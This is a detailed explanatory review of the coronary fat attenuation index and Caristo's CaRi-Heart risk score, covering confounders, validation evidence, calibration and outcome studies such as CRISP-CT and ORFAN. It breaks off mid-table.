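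The Oxford group had checked for an effect of dye in 2017. FAI values of the heart's surface fat measured with dye correlated strongly with those measured without it, and in 30 people with healthy arteries, the brightness of the dye inside the artery did not correlate with the FAI. These checks only partly address the concern raised by Wu and colleagues. Values measured with and without dye can correlate strongly even if dye raises every value by several HU, and brightness inside the artery does not indicate how much dye has reached the fat.

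Some points favor the Oxford interpretation. Wu and colleagues gave their patients a drug that increases blood flow to the heart, so the dye's effect may be smaller in an ordinary CCTA. Before any dye arrived, pericoronary fat measured over 9 HU higher than fat farther away, so dye does not create the whole gradient. The heart attack comparison also used two places in the same scan, so timing is unlikely to explain its result. The timing problem is greatest when doctors compare one patient with another, or a patient's first scan with a later one.

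Inflammation can also involve extra blood supply. Antoniades and colleagues include new and leaky small vessels among its effects on the fat. If so, dye in those vessels might strengthen a real signal of inflammation, but the CT value would no longer reflect only lipid and water.

**Fibrosis** should also push the average towards zero, because scar tissue contains little lipid, and it can remain long after inflammation has subsided. To address this, the Oxford group has looked for scarring separately. In a 2019 study that Hoang and colleagues describe, the group compared the texture of fat on CT with gene activity in 167 tissue samples and found patterns associated with fibrosis and with blood vessels. It then built a second risk marker, the fat radiomic profile, from such patterns. This marker may help researchers distinguish old damage from current inflammation, but it does not remove scar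 tissue's effect on the raw FAI.

### Does it agree with other measures of inflammation?

The standard way to image inflammation is positron emission tomography (PET), which detects a radioactive tracer, usually a form of sugar that active white blood cells absorb in large amounts. Antonopoulos and colleagues compared tracer uptake with the FAI in 40 people who had a combined PET and CT scan for other medical reasons. They counted fat as highly inflamed if its tracer uptake was above the group's median. An FAI above -113.3 HU identified 90% of the people with highly inflamed fat and wrongly flagged none of the others.

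This result came from fat under the skin of the chest, though the paper's abstract describes it as excellent detection of tissue inflammation. In fat on the surface of the heart, the FAI and tracer uptake were not associated. The paper gives a good explanation: heart muscle also absorbs the sugar, and its signal spills into the thin layer of fat beside it. Repeat readings in this fat varied by 12% to 14%. The PET comparison therefore neither confirms nor refutes the FAI around coronary arteries, the only place CaRi-Heart uses it.

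The link between the FAI and gene activity also depended on where the fat came from. In fat from under the skin, the FAI rose slightly with the ratio of inflammatory to repair-type macrophages. In fat from the heart's surface, it did not. The FAI did not track the total number of macrophages in either type of fat. The Oxford group argues that this is expected if pericoronary fat responds to the artery and is not inflamed itself. The results are consistent with that theory, but those from the heart's own fat do not confirm it.

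Researchers have also tried a different PET tracer, sodium fluoride, which heart muscle does not absorb in the same way. Antoniades and colleagues cite a study of stable patients with high-risk plaques in which pericoronary fat had higher CT values where the tracer collected. They call this proof of principle for detecting inflammation. But sodium fluoride marks tiny new calcium deposits, which often accompany inflammation, rather than inflammation itself. Newer tracers that attach to activated macrophages, such as 68Ga-DOTATATE, would allow a more direct comparison. *Targeting Inflammation Across the Myocardial Infarction Continuum* (Hoxha, Maccaferri and colleagues, 2026) describes these tracers as more specific but still emerging.

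Blood tests provide little evidence for or against the FAI, which correlates only weakly with high-sensitivity C-reactive protein. The Oxford group argues that this blood test is not specific to the arteries, so a local measure should often disagree with it. That is reasonable, but it also means the blood test cannot confirm that the FAI is right when the two differ.

Hoang and colleagues call the signal "an indirect imaging surrogate", which seems accurate. The laboratory work shows that inflammation can raise the fat's CT value, but not how often a patient's high value has another cause.

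### Does the signal fall with treatment?

If the FAI reflects inflammation, drugs that reduce inflammation should lower it. The best-known test of this involved 134 people with moderate to severe psoriasis, an inflammatory skin disease that raises the risk of CAD. Over one year, 82 took biologic drugs, which block particular cytokines, and 52 did not, according to *Perivascular adipose tissue in autoimmune rheumatic diseases*. The Oxford group reports in *Perivascular fat imaging by computed tomography (CT)* that the FAI fell significantly in the patients on biologics compared with those who used creams or light therapy.

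Doctors and patients chose the treatments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Another problem is that some of these drugs block TNF-α, one of the three cytokines that kept preadipocytes from maturing in the Oxford experiments, so they might let fat cells anywhere in the body fill with lipid. The FAI would then fall even if the artery wall stayed just as inflamed. A similar fall in the attenuation of fat far from the arteries would support this explanation.

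A small randomized pilot trial avoids some of these difficulties. It tested orticumab, an antibody against oxidized LDL, the altered cholesterol particles that provoke inflammation in artery walls. After 15 weeks, the drug had lowered the FAI in patients with psoriasis, according to the review *Epicardial Adipose Tissue as a Dynamic Modulator of Coronary Artery Disease Phenotypes*. Randomization makes other differences between the groups a less likely cause, and orticumab does not block the cytokines from the laboratory experiments. The review calls the trial's results preliminary.

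The same review describes a less encouraging result from the EKSTROM trial of patients with stable CAD. The anti-inflammatory drug colchicine reduced the volume of fat on the heart's surface but did not significantly change the fat's density on CT. This is a weak test of the FAI, because most of that fat lies too far from an artery to receive its signals. Yuvaraj and colleagues make the same point about earlier studies of this fat, which had conflicting results even on whether statins lower its CT value.

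Statins lower cholesterol and also reduce inflammation to some extent. In *Longitudinal Effects of Lipid-Lowering Treatment on High-Risk Plaque Features*, Weichsel, André and colleagues (2025) examined 216 patients at 11 centers who had two CCTAs a median of 27 months apart, and could measure pericoronary fat in 146 of them. The average CT value of the fat fell more in patients on more intensive cholesterol treatment. But the change in CT value was not related to the patient's LDL cholesterol (a correlation of 0.006) or to changes in plaque.

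One explanation is that statins reduce inflammation separately from lowering cholesterol, and the fat responds to the reduced inflammation. Another is that the patients on intensive treatment differed in some other way, since their doctors had chosen the dose. Measurement error could also hide a real relationship with plaque, because about a sixth of the full group had their second scan on a different type of scanner.

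## How does CaRi-Heart turn a scan into a score and a risk estimate?

Caristo runs CaRi-Heart as a service in which a hospital sends the company a scan and gets a report back within 48 hours. The clearest public account of the process is *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in adults with suspected coronary artery disease* (2026), in which the British institute NICE set out what it planned to assess. NICE took the description from the company, experts and public documents, and had not evaluated it independently. *Standardized measurement of coronary inflammation using cardiovascular computed tomography* (Oikonomou, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2021) adds most of the technical detail. The US service may differ in places.

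1. The hospital scans a patient aged 30 to 80 and sends Caristo the images, with details such as age, sex, smoking, diabetes and cholesterol.
2. A deep-learning network outlines the fat on the heart's surface and the space around the arteries.
3. A trained operator checks the outlines and corrects them.
4. The software calculates the FAI around the first part of three arteries: the right coronary artery, the left anterior descending artery, which runs down the front of the heart, and the left circumflex artery, which curls around its left side.
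5. It adjusts each FAI for features of the scan, the artery and the patient. The result is the FAI-Score, which it then ranks against people of the same age and sex.
6. A risk model combines the FAI-Scores with the plaque on the scan and the clinical risk factors.
7. The doctor receives the report through the hospital's image archive or as a PDF, and reads it alongside the ordinary CCTA report.

The 2021 paper's methods use deep learning for the outlining. The percentiles come from ordinary reference curves, like those on a child's growth chart. The model behind the risk estimate, which researchers call "AI-Risk", has about ten inputs, and Oikonomou and colleagues assessed it with the usual tools for regression, so it was probably a conventional survival model rather than a neural network.

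The human check seems consistent. When three trained Oxford analysts processed the scans for the study, their agreement on the FAI and FAI-Score was between 0.980 and 0.992 for the three arteries, where 1 would mean none of the variation came from the analysts. If they all started from the same automatic outline, that would explain some of the agreement. These figures also don't show whether a second scan of the same patient would give the same score.

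Oikonomou and colleagues list the inputs to the FAI-Score and the risk model but don't give the score's formula or the model's weights. Outside researchers can measure the raw FAI with their own software, but they need Caristo's software to reproduce the FAI-Score or the risk estimate.

### Why raw FAI values from two scans are hard to compare

**Tube voltage** sets the energy of the X-rays, and radiographers often lower it for slim patients to reduce the radiation dose. At lower energies, the oxygen in water absorbs X-rays much more strongly than the carbon in fat does, so fat looks darker relative to water. Body fat measures about -110 HU at 50 kiloelectronvolts and about -90 HU at 60, based on standard absorption coefficients. That difference of 20 HU is about as large as the whole range of values among the surgical patients in the 2017 Oxford study, though a change of setting on a real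 scanner won't produce exactly this shift because the beam mixes many energies.

**The scanner and its software** also matter. *Perivascular Fat*, a review of the field, lists the type of scanner and the reconstruction algorithm, which turns the raw X-ray measurements into a picture, among the causes of significant variation. Image noise can cause some of this variation because the FAI counts only voxels between -190 and -30 HU. Suppose the fat around an artery is -60 HU everywhere, and noise scatters the measured values around that with a standard deviation of 30 HU. About 16% of the voxels will land above -30 HU and be excluded, and the rest will average about -69 HU. On a better scanner with half the noise, the average will be about -61 HU, so the same fat will look healthier by about 8 HU on the noisier scanner.

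Contrast dye is the confounder whose effect has been measured most directly. An earlier Oxford-led study proposed -70.1 HU as the cut-off above which a patient is at high risk. In Wu and colleagues' repeated scans, the fat's average HU value crossed that cut-off within four seconds as the dye passed through. Oikonomou and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off may not apply to other studies, because nobody had adjusted it for such differences.

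**Anatomy** affects the measurement because the sleeve of fat being measured is as thick as the artery is wide. Around a large artery, the sleeve extends farther out, where fat normally gives more negative readings. Small arteries, unusual branching and poor images make the measurement harder, according to *Perivascular Fat*. Obesity also lowers the reading (see the previous section).

### What the FAI-Score corrects

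Oikonomou and colleagues describe the FAI-Score as the FAI weighted for technical settings such as tube voltage, the distribution of fat around each artery, and age and sex. *Perivascular Fat* gives a longer list of corrections that includes the reconstruction algorithm, scanner type and body size. Another review, *Advances in Clinical Imaging of Vascular Inflammation*, calls the score "fully corrected", which is hard to accept without a published formula. In particular, neither review explains how the score would correct for the timing of the scan relative to the dye injection.

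A direct test would be to scan the same people twice, with different settings or on different machines, and check whether the FAI-Score stays the same when the raw FAI changes. The 2021 paper doesn't report such a test. Large studies can show that the score still predicts deaths despite differences between hospitals, but they may not include much variety in scanners. *Assessment of Coronary Inflammatory Risk From Noncontrast Cardiac Computed Tomography* (Chan, Gissler and colleagues, 2026) covered 19,110 British patients and scanners from four manufacturers, but 89% of the patients were scanned on Siemens machines and only 73 people on Philips machines.

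The FAI-Score is a unitless number that ranges from near 0 to 96 in the paper's plots. It tends to rise with age, so a score that is ordinary at 75 may be high at 45. The score's percentile accounts for this by comparing the patient with others of the same age and sex. A patient at the 90th percentile has a higher score than about 90% of comparable people in the reference group. That group consisted of patients whose doctors had ordered a CCTA, so it doesn't represent the general population.

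Including age in the score also makes the evidence for it harder to interpret. Yuvaraj and colleagues note that the raw FAI around the left circumflex artery was linked to deaths from all causes but not to cardiac deaths. The FAI-Score for that artery did predict cardiac deaths in the same patients. Removing technical noise might explain the improvement, but so might adding age and sex, which predict death by themselves.

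The adjusted hazard ratios don't establish whether the score predicts death independently of age and sex. *A cloud-based medical device for predicting cardiac risk* (Westwood, Armstrong and Krijkamp, 2024), a review for Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, lists smoking, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes, plaque and the volume of fat on the heart as the factors the analysis adjusted for, but not age or sex. Oikonomou and colleagues provide better evidence, because they also found a graded link between death and the *percentile*, which already accounts for both.

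### How the risk model was built

CaRi-Heart Risk began as an estimate of the chance of cardiac death within eight years. Its inputs were:

- the FAI-Scores;
- the modified Duke index, which grades coronary disease by the number, severity and position of narrowings;
- age and sex;
- diabetes, smoking, high blood pressure and high cholesterol.

A standard survival model multiplies a baseline death rate by a factor calculated from such inputs, then converts the result into a percentage risk. Suppose someone with average inputs has a 2% risk of dying over eight years, and so a 0.98 chance of surviving. A patient whose inputs triple the death rate has a survival chance of 0.98³, or 0.941, which is a 5.9% risk. If the baseline is wrong for the population, everyone's percentage will be wrong, even if the model ranks patients well.

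Oikonomou and colleagues fitted the model to 2,040 patients from the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio and tested it on 1,872 from Erlangen University Hospital in Germany.

| | Cleveland (training) | Erlangen (validation) |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 2008–2016 | 2005–2009 |
| Median age | 53 | 62 |
| Severe enough narrowing to count as obstructive CAD | 14% | 25% |
| Median follow-up | 4.5 years | 6 years |
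| Deaths from any cause | 85 | 114 |
| Cardiac deaths | 48 | 26, plus 16 of unknown cause |

These are the patients of CRISP-CT, the 2018 study that first linked the FAI to later deaths. Both studies total 3,912 patients, and Oikonomou and colleagues state that both cohorts were part of CRISP-CT. The Oxford group therefore already knew that pericoronary fat predicted death in these cohorts when it built the model, so the 2021 paper isn't a second confirmation of that finding.

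The Erlangen test still has some value, since the researchers set the model's weights without using the German deaths. But they used the German scans, together with the American ones, to draw the reference curves for the FAI-Score. A fully independent test would need patients whose data had not been used to develop either the measure or the model.

Caristo supplied the CaRi-Heart analyses, and five of the 18 authors were its employees, one of whom worked on the statistics. Four authors, including Antoniades, were founders and shareholders of the company.

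### How the model performed in that study

In Cleveland, the C-statistic was 0.833. A model usually performs better on the patients used to build it, so the researchers estimated this effect by refitting the model on resampled versions of the cohort, and lowered the figure to 0.809. That is good discrimination, but the model was built on only about five cardiac deaths per input, and a traditional rule of thumb is at least ten.

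They then compared CaRi-Heart Risk with a clinical model made up of age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and smoking. The score improved the C-statistic by 0.085 in Cleveland, the training group, and by 0.149 in Erlangen, the validation group. New models usually improve less in validation than in training. Erlangen had 26 cardiac deaths, so chance could have affected the result there considerably.

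Part of any such gain comes from plaque, which a cardiologist can already see on the CCTA. A fairer comparison is with the clinical model plus the Duke plaque index. Westwood and colleagues report 0.863 for CaRi-Heart Risk and 0.733 for that model. The difference of 0.130 is large, and the FAI-Score is the obvious candidate to explain it. But the figures are for the two cohorts combined, and more than half of those patients supplied the data used to train the CaRi-Heart model.

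The paper also reports a negative predictive value of 99.3%, meaning that 99.3% of patients with a predicted risk below 10% did not die of a cardiac cause. This figure is high partly because cardiac deaths were rare. Only 2.4% of the Cleveland patients had a recorded cardiac death, so predicting that no patient would die of a cardiac cause would have been right 97.6% of the time.

CaRi-Heart's predicted risks were moderately too high for the Cleveland patients with the highest predictions. The paper's calibration plot, which compares predicted with actual risk, covers only Cleveland, though Erlangen would have been more useful to check. The German patients were older, had more coronary disease and were followed for longer, yet a smaller share had a recorded cardiac death (1.4%, against 2.4% in Cleveland). Cardiac causes accounted for 56% of all deaths in Cleveland and 23% in Erlangen. The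 hospitals may have treated patients or classified deaths differently. In either case, a baseline set in one might not suit the other. *Cardiac imaging highlights from European Society of Cardiology 2024* reports that the later ORFAN study found good alignment between predicted and observed events in its British patients.

Oikonomou and colleagues also used decision curve analysis to estimate whether CaRi-Heart Risk would lead to better treatment choices than the clinical model. The method counts the patients correctly selected for treatment and subtracts a penalty for each one selected needlessly. The penalty depends on the risk at which a doctor would treat. A doctor who treats at a 5% risk is in effect willing to treat 19 people needlessly to reach one who would have died, so each needless treatment subtracts 1/19 of a point. CaRi-Heart Risk scored better at thresholds from 1% to 10%.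 The analysis used past records, so no doctor saw the result or changed a prescription because of it.

Estimates of how many patients would change risk category vary. The paper reports that 611 patients (15.6%) moved up and 662 (16.9%) moved down when CaRi-Heart Risk replaced the clinical model. Westwood and colleagues count 375 moving up and 304 moving down in the same cohorts, possibly because they used broader categories. Large jumps were rare by their count. Of 3,066 patients with a risk below 5% under the clinical model, 53 had a risk above 10% under CaRi-Heart Risk.

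### From a percentage to a risk category

The eight-year version has cut-offs at 5% and 10%. Westwood and colleagues report that 78% of the 3,912 patients were in the low band (below 5%), 11% in the medium band and 11% in the high band (above 10%). Caristo's labels are more severe. *Cost-effectiveness of a novel AI technology to quantify coronary inflammation* reports that a 7% risk is "high" under the rules for version 2.5 of the software.

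| Category | 8-year risk of cardiac death | FAI-Score percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Low/medium | Below 5% | Below the 75th in the left anterior descending and right coronary arteries, and below the 95th in the left circumflex |
| High | 5% to below 10% | 75th to 90th in either of the first two arteries, or above the 95th in the left circumflex |
| Very high | 10% or more | Above the 90th in the left anterior descending or right coronary artery |

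Either column alone can put a patient in a higher category. A 45-year-old with a 1% risk of cardiac death would be "very high" risk if their FAI-Score in the right coronary artery were at the 92nd percentile.

Oikonomou and colleagues defend this use of the score. They argue that a young person with inflamed arteries has a low eight-year risk mainly because of their age, but may have a high lifetime risk. They compare this to inherited high cholesterol, which doctors treat early regardless of the risk a calculator predicts. The comparison is reasonable as a hypothesis, but the case for treating inherited high cholesterol does not rest on a percentile from a CT scan.

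A percentile rule also flags a fixed share of the reference group, however healthy its members are. By definition, a quarter of the group is above the 75th percentile in the left anterior descending artery, a quarter is above it in the right coronary artery, and 5% are above the 95th in the left circumflex. Depending on how much these subsets overlap, the FAI-Score alone would class between 25% and 55% of the reference group as high or very high risk. Only 22% of the patients in the 2021 paper had an estimated risk of 5% or more.

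This may help explain a result from a British chest pain clinic. In *Computed Tomography Angiography-Derived Pericoronary Fat Attenuation Index and AI-Based Cardiovascular Risk Score*, published in November 2026, CaRi-Heart classified 54.5% of patients with normal or mildly diseased arteries as high-risk, which the study describes as an eight-year risk of cardiac death above 5%. If the percentile rule put some of these patients in the high-risk category, their estimated risk could have been much lower, and a doctor who read only the category would not know.

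### Eight years or ten?

European descriptions of CaRi-Heart Risk have mostly used the eight-year horizon. Caristo Diagnostics (2023) described it as the eight-year risk of a "fatal heart attack", which is narrower than the study's measure, cardiac death, because that also included deaths from heart failure and abnormal rhythms. NICE was still describing an eight-year estimate in March 2026. Caristo's announcement of the US authorization instead gives the 10-year risk of *cardiovascular* death, which also includes deaths from causes such as stroke.

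Caristo did not explain the change in its announcement. It has probably changed the model, because the US wording is specific about both the period and the cause of death. A 10-year estimate of a broader outcome needs at least a new baseline, but Caristo has not said publicly whether it also changed the inputs or their weights. The difference could also come from loose wording, since a 2024 joint release by Caristo and Venturi Cardiology, a British clinic offering the test, referred to risk over "the next 8-10 years".

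The original data could not have supported a 10-year estimate. The longest follow-up was 8.8 years in Cleveland and 9.1 years in Erlangen, and half of the Cleveland patients had less than 4.5 years. Caristo must have used later records or other patients, or extended the curve beyond its data. ORFAN is a likely source. In that study, Chan and colleagues used cardiovascular death as their main outcome, recorded 536 such deaths, and followed a quarter of their patients for about 10 years or more. However, they tested the FAI-Score, not CaRi-Heart Risk. No known public study compares the 10-year estimates with the deaths that followed, so the published accuracy figures for the eight-year model can't be assumed to apply to the 10-year estimates.

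The change from an eight-year to a 10-year risk also affects the cut-offs. At a constant death rate, a 5% risk over eight years equals 6.2% over 10, and a 10% risk equals 12.3%. The true equivalents are probably higher, because death rates rise with age and the new outcome includes more causes of death. If Caristo kept the cut-offs at 5% and 10%, some patients would move into a higher category without being any sicker. The cut-offs for the 10-year version are not public either.

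One British patient's result seems to come from the newer version. James Elwin, a 75-year-old retired lecturer, had crushing chest pain while rowing in May and was sent for a CCTA in Oxford, according to LBC's *NHS approves AI tool that predicts heart attacks a decade in advance*. CaRi-Heart put his risk of a fatal cardiovascular event in the next 10 years at 13.4%, in the "very high" category. If the estimate is accurate, about 13 of every 100 people with the same result will die of cardiovascular disease within 10 years.

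At a constant death rate, 13.4% over 10 years is equivalent to 10.9% over eight, just above the older version's threshold for "very high". Elwin's doctors raised his statin dose, and he now takes aspirin. LBC does not give his FAI-Score percentiles, so readers can't tell how much of the 13.4% reflects the fat around his arteries rather than his age (75) and sex.

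## How well does the score predict death, and does it add to calcium and plaque measurements?

The evidence that pericoronary fat predicts death comes mainly from three Oxford-led studies. CRISP-CT tested the raw FAI, and the first large report from ORFAN tested the FAI-Score and CaRi-Heart Risk. The third study, published in *JAMA Cardiology* in November 2026, also used ORFAN patients and examined what the FAI-Score adds to the calcium score.

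| | CRISP-CT (2018) | ORFAN, cohort B (2024) | *JAMA Cardiology* study (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with fat measured | 3,912 | 3,393 | 19,110 |
| Median follow-up | 6 years in Erlangen, 4.5 in Cleveland | 7.7 years | About 6.7 years |
| Deaths | 74 cardiac | 339 cardiac | 536 cardiovascular |

### CRISP-CT and the -70.1 HU cutoff

Oikonomou, Marwan and colleagues (2018), in *Non-invasive detection of coronary inflammation using computed tomography*, analyzed existing scans from Erlangen and Cleveland. Analysts in Oxford measured the fat without knowing which patients had died. The study was post hoc: the researchers chose the question after the hospitals had set up their cohorts, which gives researchers more freedom to choose the analysis that works best. For example, they measured three arteries but based the main results on the right coronary artery alone, saying that its readings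 largely duplicated those from the left anterior descending artery. The FAI around the third artery, the left circumflex, did not significantly predict cardiac death.

Patients whose FAI was one standard deviation higher (about 8.6 HU) had roughly twice the rate of cardiac death. In Erlangen the hazard ratio was 2.15, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 1.33 to 3.48. In Cleveland it was 2.06 (1.50 to 2.83). Both ratios are adjusted for age, sex, the usual risk factors, tube voltage, the extent of coronary disease and the number of high-risk plaque features.

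To get a yes-or-no test, the researchers chose the FAI cutoff that best separated Erlangen patients who died of cardiac causes from everyone else, which was -70.1 HU. Erlangen patients at or above this value died of cardiac causes at 9.04 times the rate of the others (3.35 to 24.40). Part of that ratio comes from fitting the cutoff to those same deaths, so the Cleveland ratio of 5.62 (2.90 to 10.88) is the fairer estimate.

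Only 5.9% of the Erlangen patients and 7.0% of the Cleveland patients with an FAI above the cutoff died of a cardiac cause during the period studied (the cutoff's positive predictive value). Nearly half of the Cleveland patients who died of cardiac causes had an FAI below the cutoff.

The small number of deaths is the study's main weakness. Erlangen had 26 cardiac deaths, and the adjusted model contained about 11 variables, or two to three deaths per variable. When the researchers also adjusted for calcium in the 1,415 Erlangen patients who had a calcium score, the hazard ratio rose to 12.83, with a confidence interval from 2.76 to 59.56. The FAI probably added predictive information beyond calcium in that group, but the interval is too wide to show how much.

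In Erlangen, a high FAI was only weakly linked to deaths from non-cardiac causes (1.66, with an interval of 0.95 to 2.90, which is consistent with no effect). This supports the idea that the FAI reflects the coronary arteries and not just poor health.

Oikonomou and colleagues also suggested that treatment might remove the risk. Among patients whose doctors recommended starting a statin or aspirin after the scan, the hazard ratio for a high FAI was 2.85 (0.44 to 18.49). Among those whose doctors recommended no change, it was 18.71 (2.01 to 174.04). These intervals overlap so much that chance could easily explain the difference, and the study did not randomize treatment.

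All the patients had a clinical reason for their scan. The paper said the FAI's value in people without symptoms was unclear, and that the measure was not meant to create new reasons for doing a CCTA.

### ORFAN and the deaths of people without a severe narrowing

The Oxford group built CaRi-Heart Risk from the same two cohorts, so it still needed a test on new patients. *Inflammatory risk and cardiovascular events in patients without obstructive coronary artery disease* (Chan, Wahome and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test in Britain.

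The researchers first described what happened to 40,091 consecutive patients (cohort A) who had a CCTA at eight UK hospitals between 2010 and 2021. The median follow-up was 2.7 years. They did not report the FAI-Score for this group, so 40,091 is not the number of people in whom they tested CaRi-Heart.

| Cohort A | Without obstructive CAD | With obstructive CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 32,533 (81.1%) | 7,558 (18.9%) |
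| MACE | 2,857 (66.3% of the total) | 1,450 (33.7%) |
| Cardiac deaths | 1,118 (63.7% of the total) | 636 (36.3%) |
| Share of the group with MACE | 8.8% | 19.2% |

Two-thirds of the events happened to people whose scans showed no severe narrowing. But these people made up four-fifths of the cohort, and each was less than half as likely to have an event as someone with obstructive disease. Their event rate was still high. It works out at about 3% a year, which LBC also reported when the test was approved for NHS use in England.

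Chan and colleagues counted a narrowing as obstructive if it was at least 70%, or at least 50% in the left main artery, so someone with a 60% narrowing of another artery was classed as not having obstructive disease. Some patients had already had a heart attack or a stent. After adjustment for age, drugs, past disease and other risk factors, people with obstructive disease had a 42% higher rate of cardiac death than people without it. This is a modest difference for the finding that cardiologists mainly look for on these scans, and it supports the case for measuring something else as well.

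### Which patients the ratio of 29.8 compares

Chan and colleagues tested the fat measurement in cohort B, 3,393 patients scanned between 2010 and 2015 at the Royal Brompton and Harefield hospitals in London. They analyzed the scans with CaRi-Heart version 2.5 and locked the results before linking them to the outcomes, which protects against adjusting the measurements to fit the deaths. During follow-up, 706 patients (20.8%) had MACE and 339 (10.0%) died of cardiac causes. In CRISP-CT, 1.9% had a confirmed cardiac death. The two hospitals specialize in heart and lung disease, so they may see sicker patients than most.

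The most striking result in the paper is a hazard ratio of 29.8 (13.9 to 63.9) for cardiac death. It compares 494 people whose FAI-Score was in the top quarter in all three arteries with 558 people whose score was in the bottom quarter in all three. The comparison leaves out everyone with one or two arteries in the top quarter. It also leaves out about half of the cohort, who had no artery in the top quarter but did not have all three in the bottom quarter. For MACE, the same comparison gave a hazard ratio of 12.6 (8.5 to 18.6).

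Judging by the numbers printed beneath the survival curves, about 122 of the 494 people with high scores (25%) died of cardiac causes, compared with about 6 of the 558 with low scores (1%). Among patients without obstructive disease, the ratio was 18.5 (7.9 to 43.7), based on about 43 deaths among 274 people with high scores and 5 among 538 with low scores. The differences in both absolute and relative risk are large, and with so many deaths in the high-score group, they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

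It is less certain whether inflammation explains the deaths. About 67 of the 122 deaths came within two years of the scan. An inflamed plaque can rupture at any time, but so many early deaths could also occur if patients already had serious heart disease, such as advanced heart failure, when they were scanned.

Age is another possible explanation. Because the FAI-Score tends to rise with age, people in the top quarter in all three arteries were probably older than those in the bottom quarter. The paper's adjusted results for the score do not include age as a separate factor.

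Deaths from other causes provide a rough check on whether the score is specific to the coronary arteries. In the first four years, about 72 of the 494 people with high scores (15%) left the analysis without having had a heart attack, heart failure or a cardiac death, compared with 7 of the 558 with low scores (1%). Every patient had entered the study by 2015 and the records ran until March 2021, so most of these people had probably died of something else. Such a sharp difference in deaths from causes like cancer or pneumonia would be expected if the score partly tracks age, but not if it is specific to the coronary arteries. The gap in cardiac deaths over the same four years was even larger, so age and frailty may not explain all of it.

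Results for one artery at a time are less dramatic. The rate of cardiac death rose by a factor of 1.67 with each standard deviation of FAI-Score around the left anterior descending artery, and by 1.30 (1.22 to 1.40) after adjustment for risk factors, drugs, past procedures and narrowing. Adjustment reduced the factor from 1.95 to 1.43 around the left circumflex and from 1.55 to 1.25 around the right coronary artery. About half of the association remained in each artery, measured on the logarithmic scale that survival models use.

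The 29.8 figure also doesn't correspond to anything in the product's risk estimate, because version 2.5 uses only the highest of the three FAI-Scores and ignores how many arteries are inflamed. Chan and colleagues suggested that a future version might include the number of inflamed arteries. They had not retrained the model because regulations required them to test it in its locked form.

### CaRi-Heart Risk and its calibration

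The second well-known ORFAN ratio, 6.75 (5.17 to 8.82), compares the rate of cardiac death in the 913 cohort B patients whom CaRi-Heart classed as "very high" risk with the rate in the 1,804 it classed as "low or medium". The 662 "high" patients had a ratio of 2.47 (1.77 to 3.45) against the same "low or medium" group. For MACE, the "very high" group's ratio was 4.68.

Age is not a problem for this result in the way it is for the FAI-Score, because a doctor estimating a patient's risk of death can use a model that includes age, as all the ordinary calculators do. But the figure does not show how much of the prediction comes from the fat.

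The "very high" ratio was 4.56 (3.17 to 6.56) among patients without obstructive disease, the group Caristo most wants doctors to test, and 5.1 among those with little or no visible plaque.

Chan and colleagues described the calibration as excellent overall and in patients without obstructive disease, but reported that the categories appeared to overestimate risk in patients with obstructive disease. They attributed this to treatment, because a severe narrowing on the scan leads to stents, bypass surgery or stronger drugs, which can prevent some of the deaths that the model predicts. This is a common problem in testing predictions that doctors act on.

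The paper's counts fit the first claim well but not the second. The table shows cardiac deaths within eight years, inferred from the numbers beneath the survival curves. The percentages slightly understate the true risk because some patients had less than eight years of follow-up.

| Category, with its band of 8-year risk | Without obstructive CAD | With obstructive CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium (below 5%) | 45 of 1,621 (2.8%) | 17 of 183 (9.3%) |
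| High (5% to below 10%) | 31 of 495 (6.3%) | 28 of 167 (16.8%) |
| Very high (10% or more) | 60 of 524 (11.5%) | 122 of 389 (31.4%) |

In patients without obstructive disease, all three results fall within the stated bands. In patients with obstructive disease, deaths in the two lower categories were well above the top of their bands, so the score appears to underestimate their risk. The paper's predicted curves may come from a survival model fitted to these same patients, which could explain the mismatch. If so, the curves would not test the 5% and 10% limits. Whatever the reason, a "low or medium" result should not reassure a patient whose scan shows a severe narrowing.

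### What a gain in the C-statistic adds

To find out how much a new test improves on the information a doctor already has, researchers add the test to an existing model and see whether the C-statistic rises. Hazard ratios between extreme groups do not show this improvement.

The ORFAN comparison started with QRISK3, the calculator British doctors use to estimate 10-year cardiovascular risk. The researchers then added CAD-RADS, a standard grading of narrowing on CCTA, and finally CaRi-Heart Risk.

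| C-statistic for cardiac death over 10 years | All patients | Without obstructive CAD | With obstructive CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK3 | 0.831 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| QRISK3 and CAD-RADS | 0.838 | 0.788 | 0.732 |
| QRISK3, CAD-RADS and CaRi-Heart Risk | 0.854 | 0.816 | 0.773 |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of patients without obstructive disease, one person in each pair died of a cardiac cause within 10 years and the other did not. In 788 pairs, QRISK3 with CAD-RADS would give the higher risk to the person who died. Adding CaRi-Heart Risk would raise that to 816 pairs, a gain of 28. In the whole cohort, the gain would be 16 pairs per 1,000.

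A small rise in the C-statistic can still matter. Many of the patient pairs it compares are easy to rank by age alone, such as an 80-year-old with diabetes and a healthy 45-year-old, so a new test can improve only the harder pairs. But the statistic ignores how far the predicted risk moves, so it cannot show how many patients would cross the threshold at which a doctor prescribes a drug. The paper also reports a net reclassification improvement of 0.38 for cardiac death. This version of the measure has the same limitation, because it counts any movement of the estimate in the right direction, however small.

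Gains were much larger in the original cohorts. In CRISP-CT, adding the FAI cutoff to a model with risk factors and plaque raised the C-statistic from 0.763 to 0.838 in Cleveland, and from 0.913 to 0.962 in Erlangen. The 2021 paper on CaRi-Heart Risk also reported gains several times those in ORFAN, although it compared the product with a simpler clinical model. Chan and colleagues said QRISK3 was hard to improve on in ORFAN partly because its developers had built it from British health records covering much the same period, which gave it an advantage over a model trained in Ohio.

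ORFAN also doesn't show how much of the gain in prediction came from the fat and how much from the model's other inputs. The cohort had no high-sensitivity C-reactive protein measurements, so the study could not test whether the score improves on that inexpensive blood test.

American doctors use PREVENT rather than QRISK3, so a comparison with PREVENT is more useful to them. Caristo Diagnostics (2026) announced a conference abstract on the FAI-Score's value beyond PREVENT, but gave only its title.

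### Patients with a calcium score of zero

The *JAMA Cardiology* study tested whether the FAI-Score predicts cardiovascular death in people with the same amount of calcium. All the patients had both a CCTA and a scan without dye. *Coronary Inflammation More Informative than CAC in Predicting CVD* (Weber, 2026) gives most of the event counts, and the rest follow by subtraction.

| Calcium score | Patients | Cardiovascular deaths | MACE |
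|---|---|---|---|
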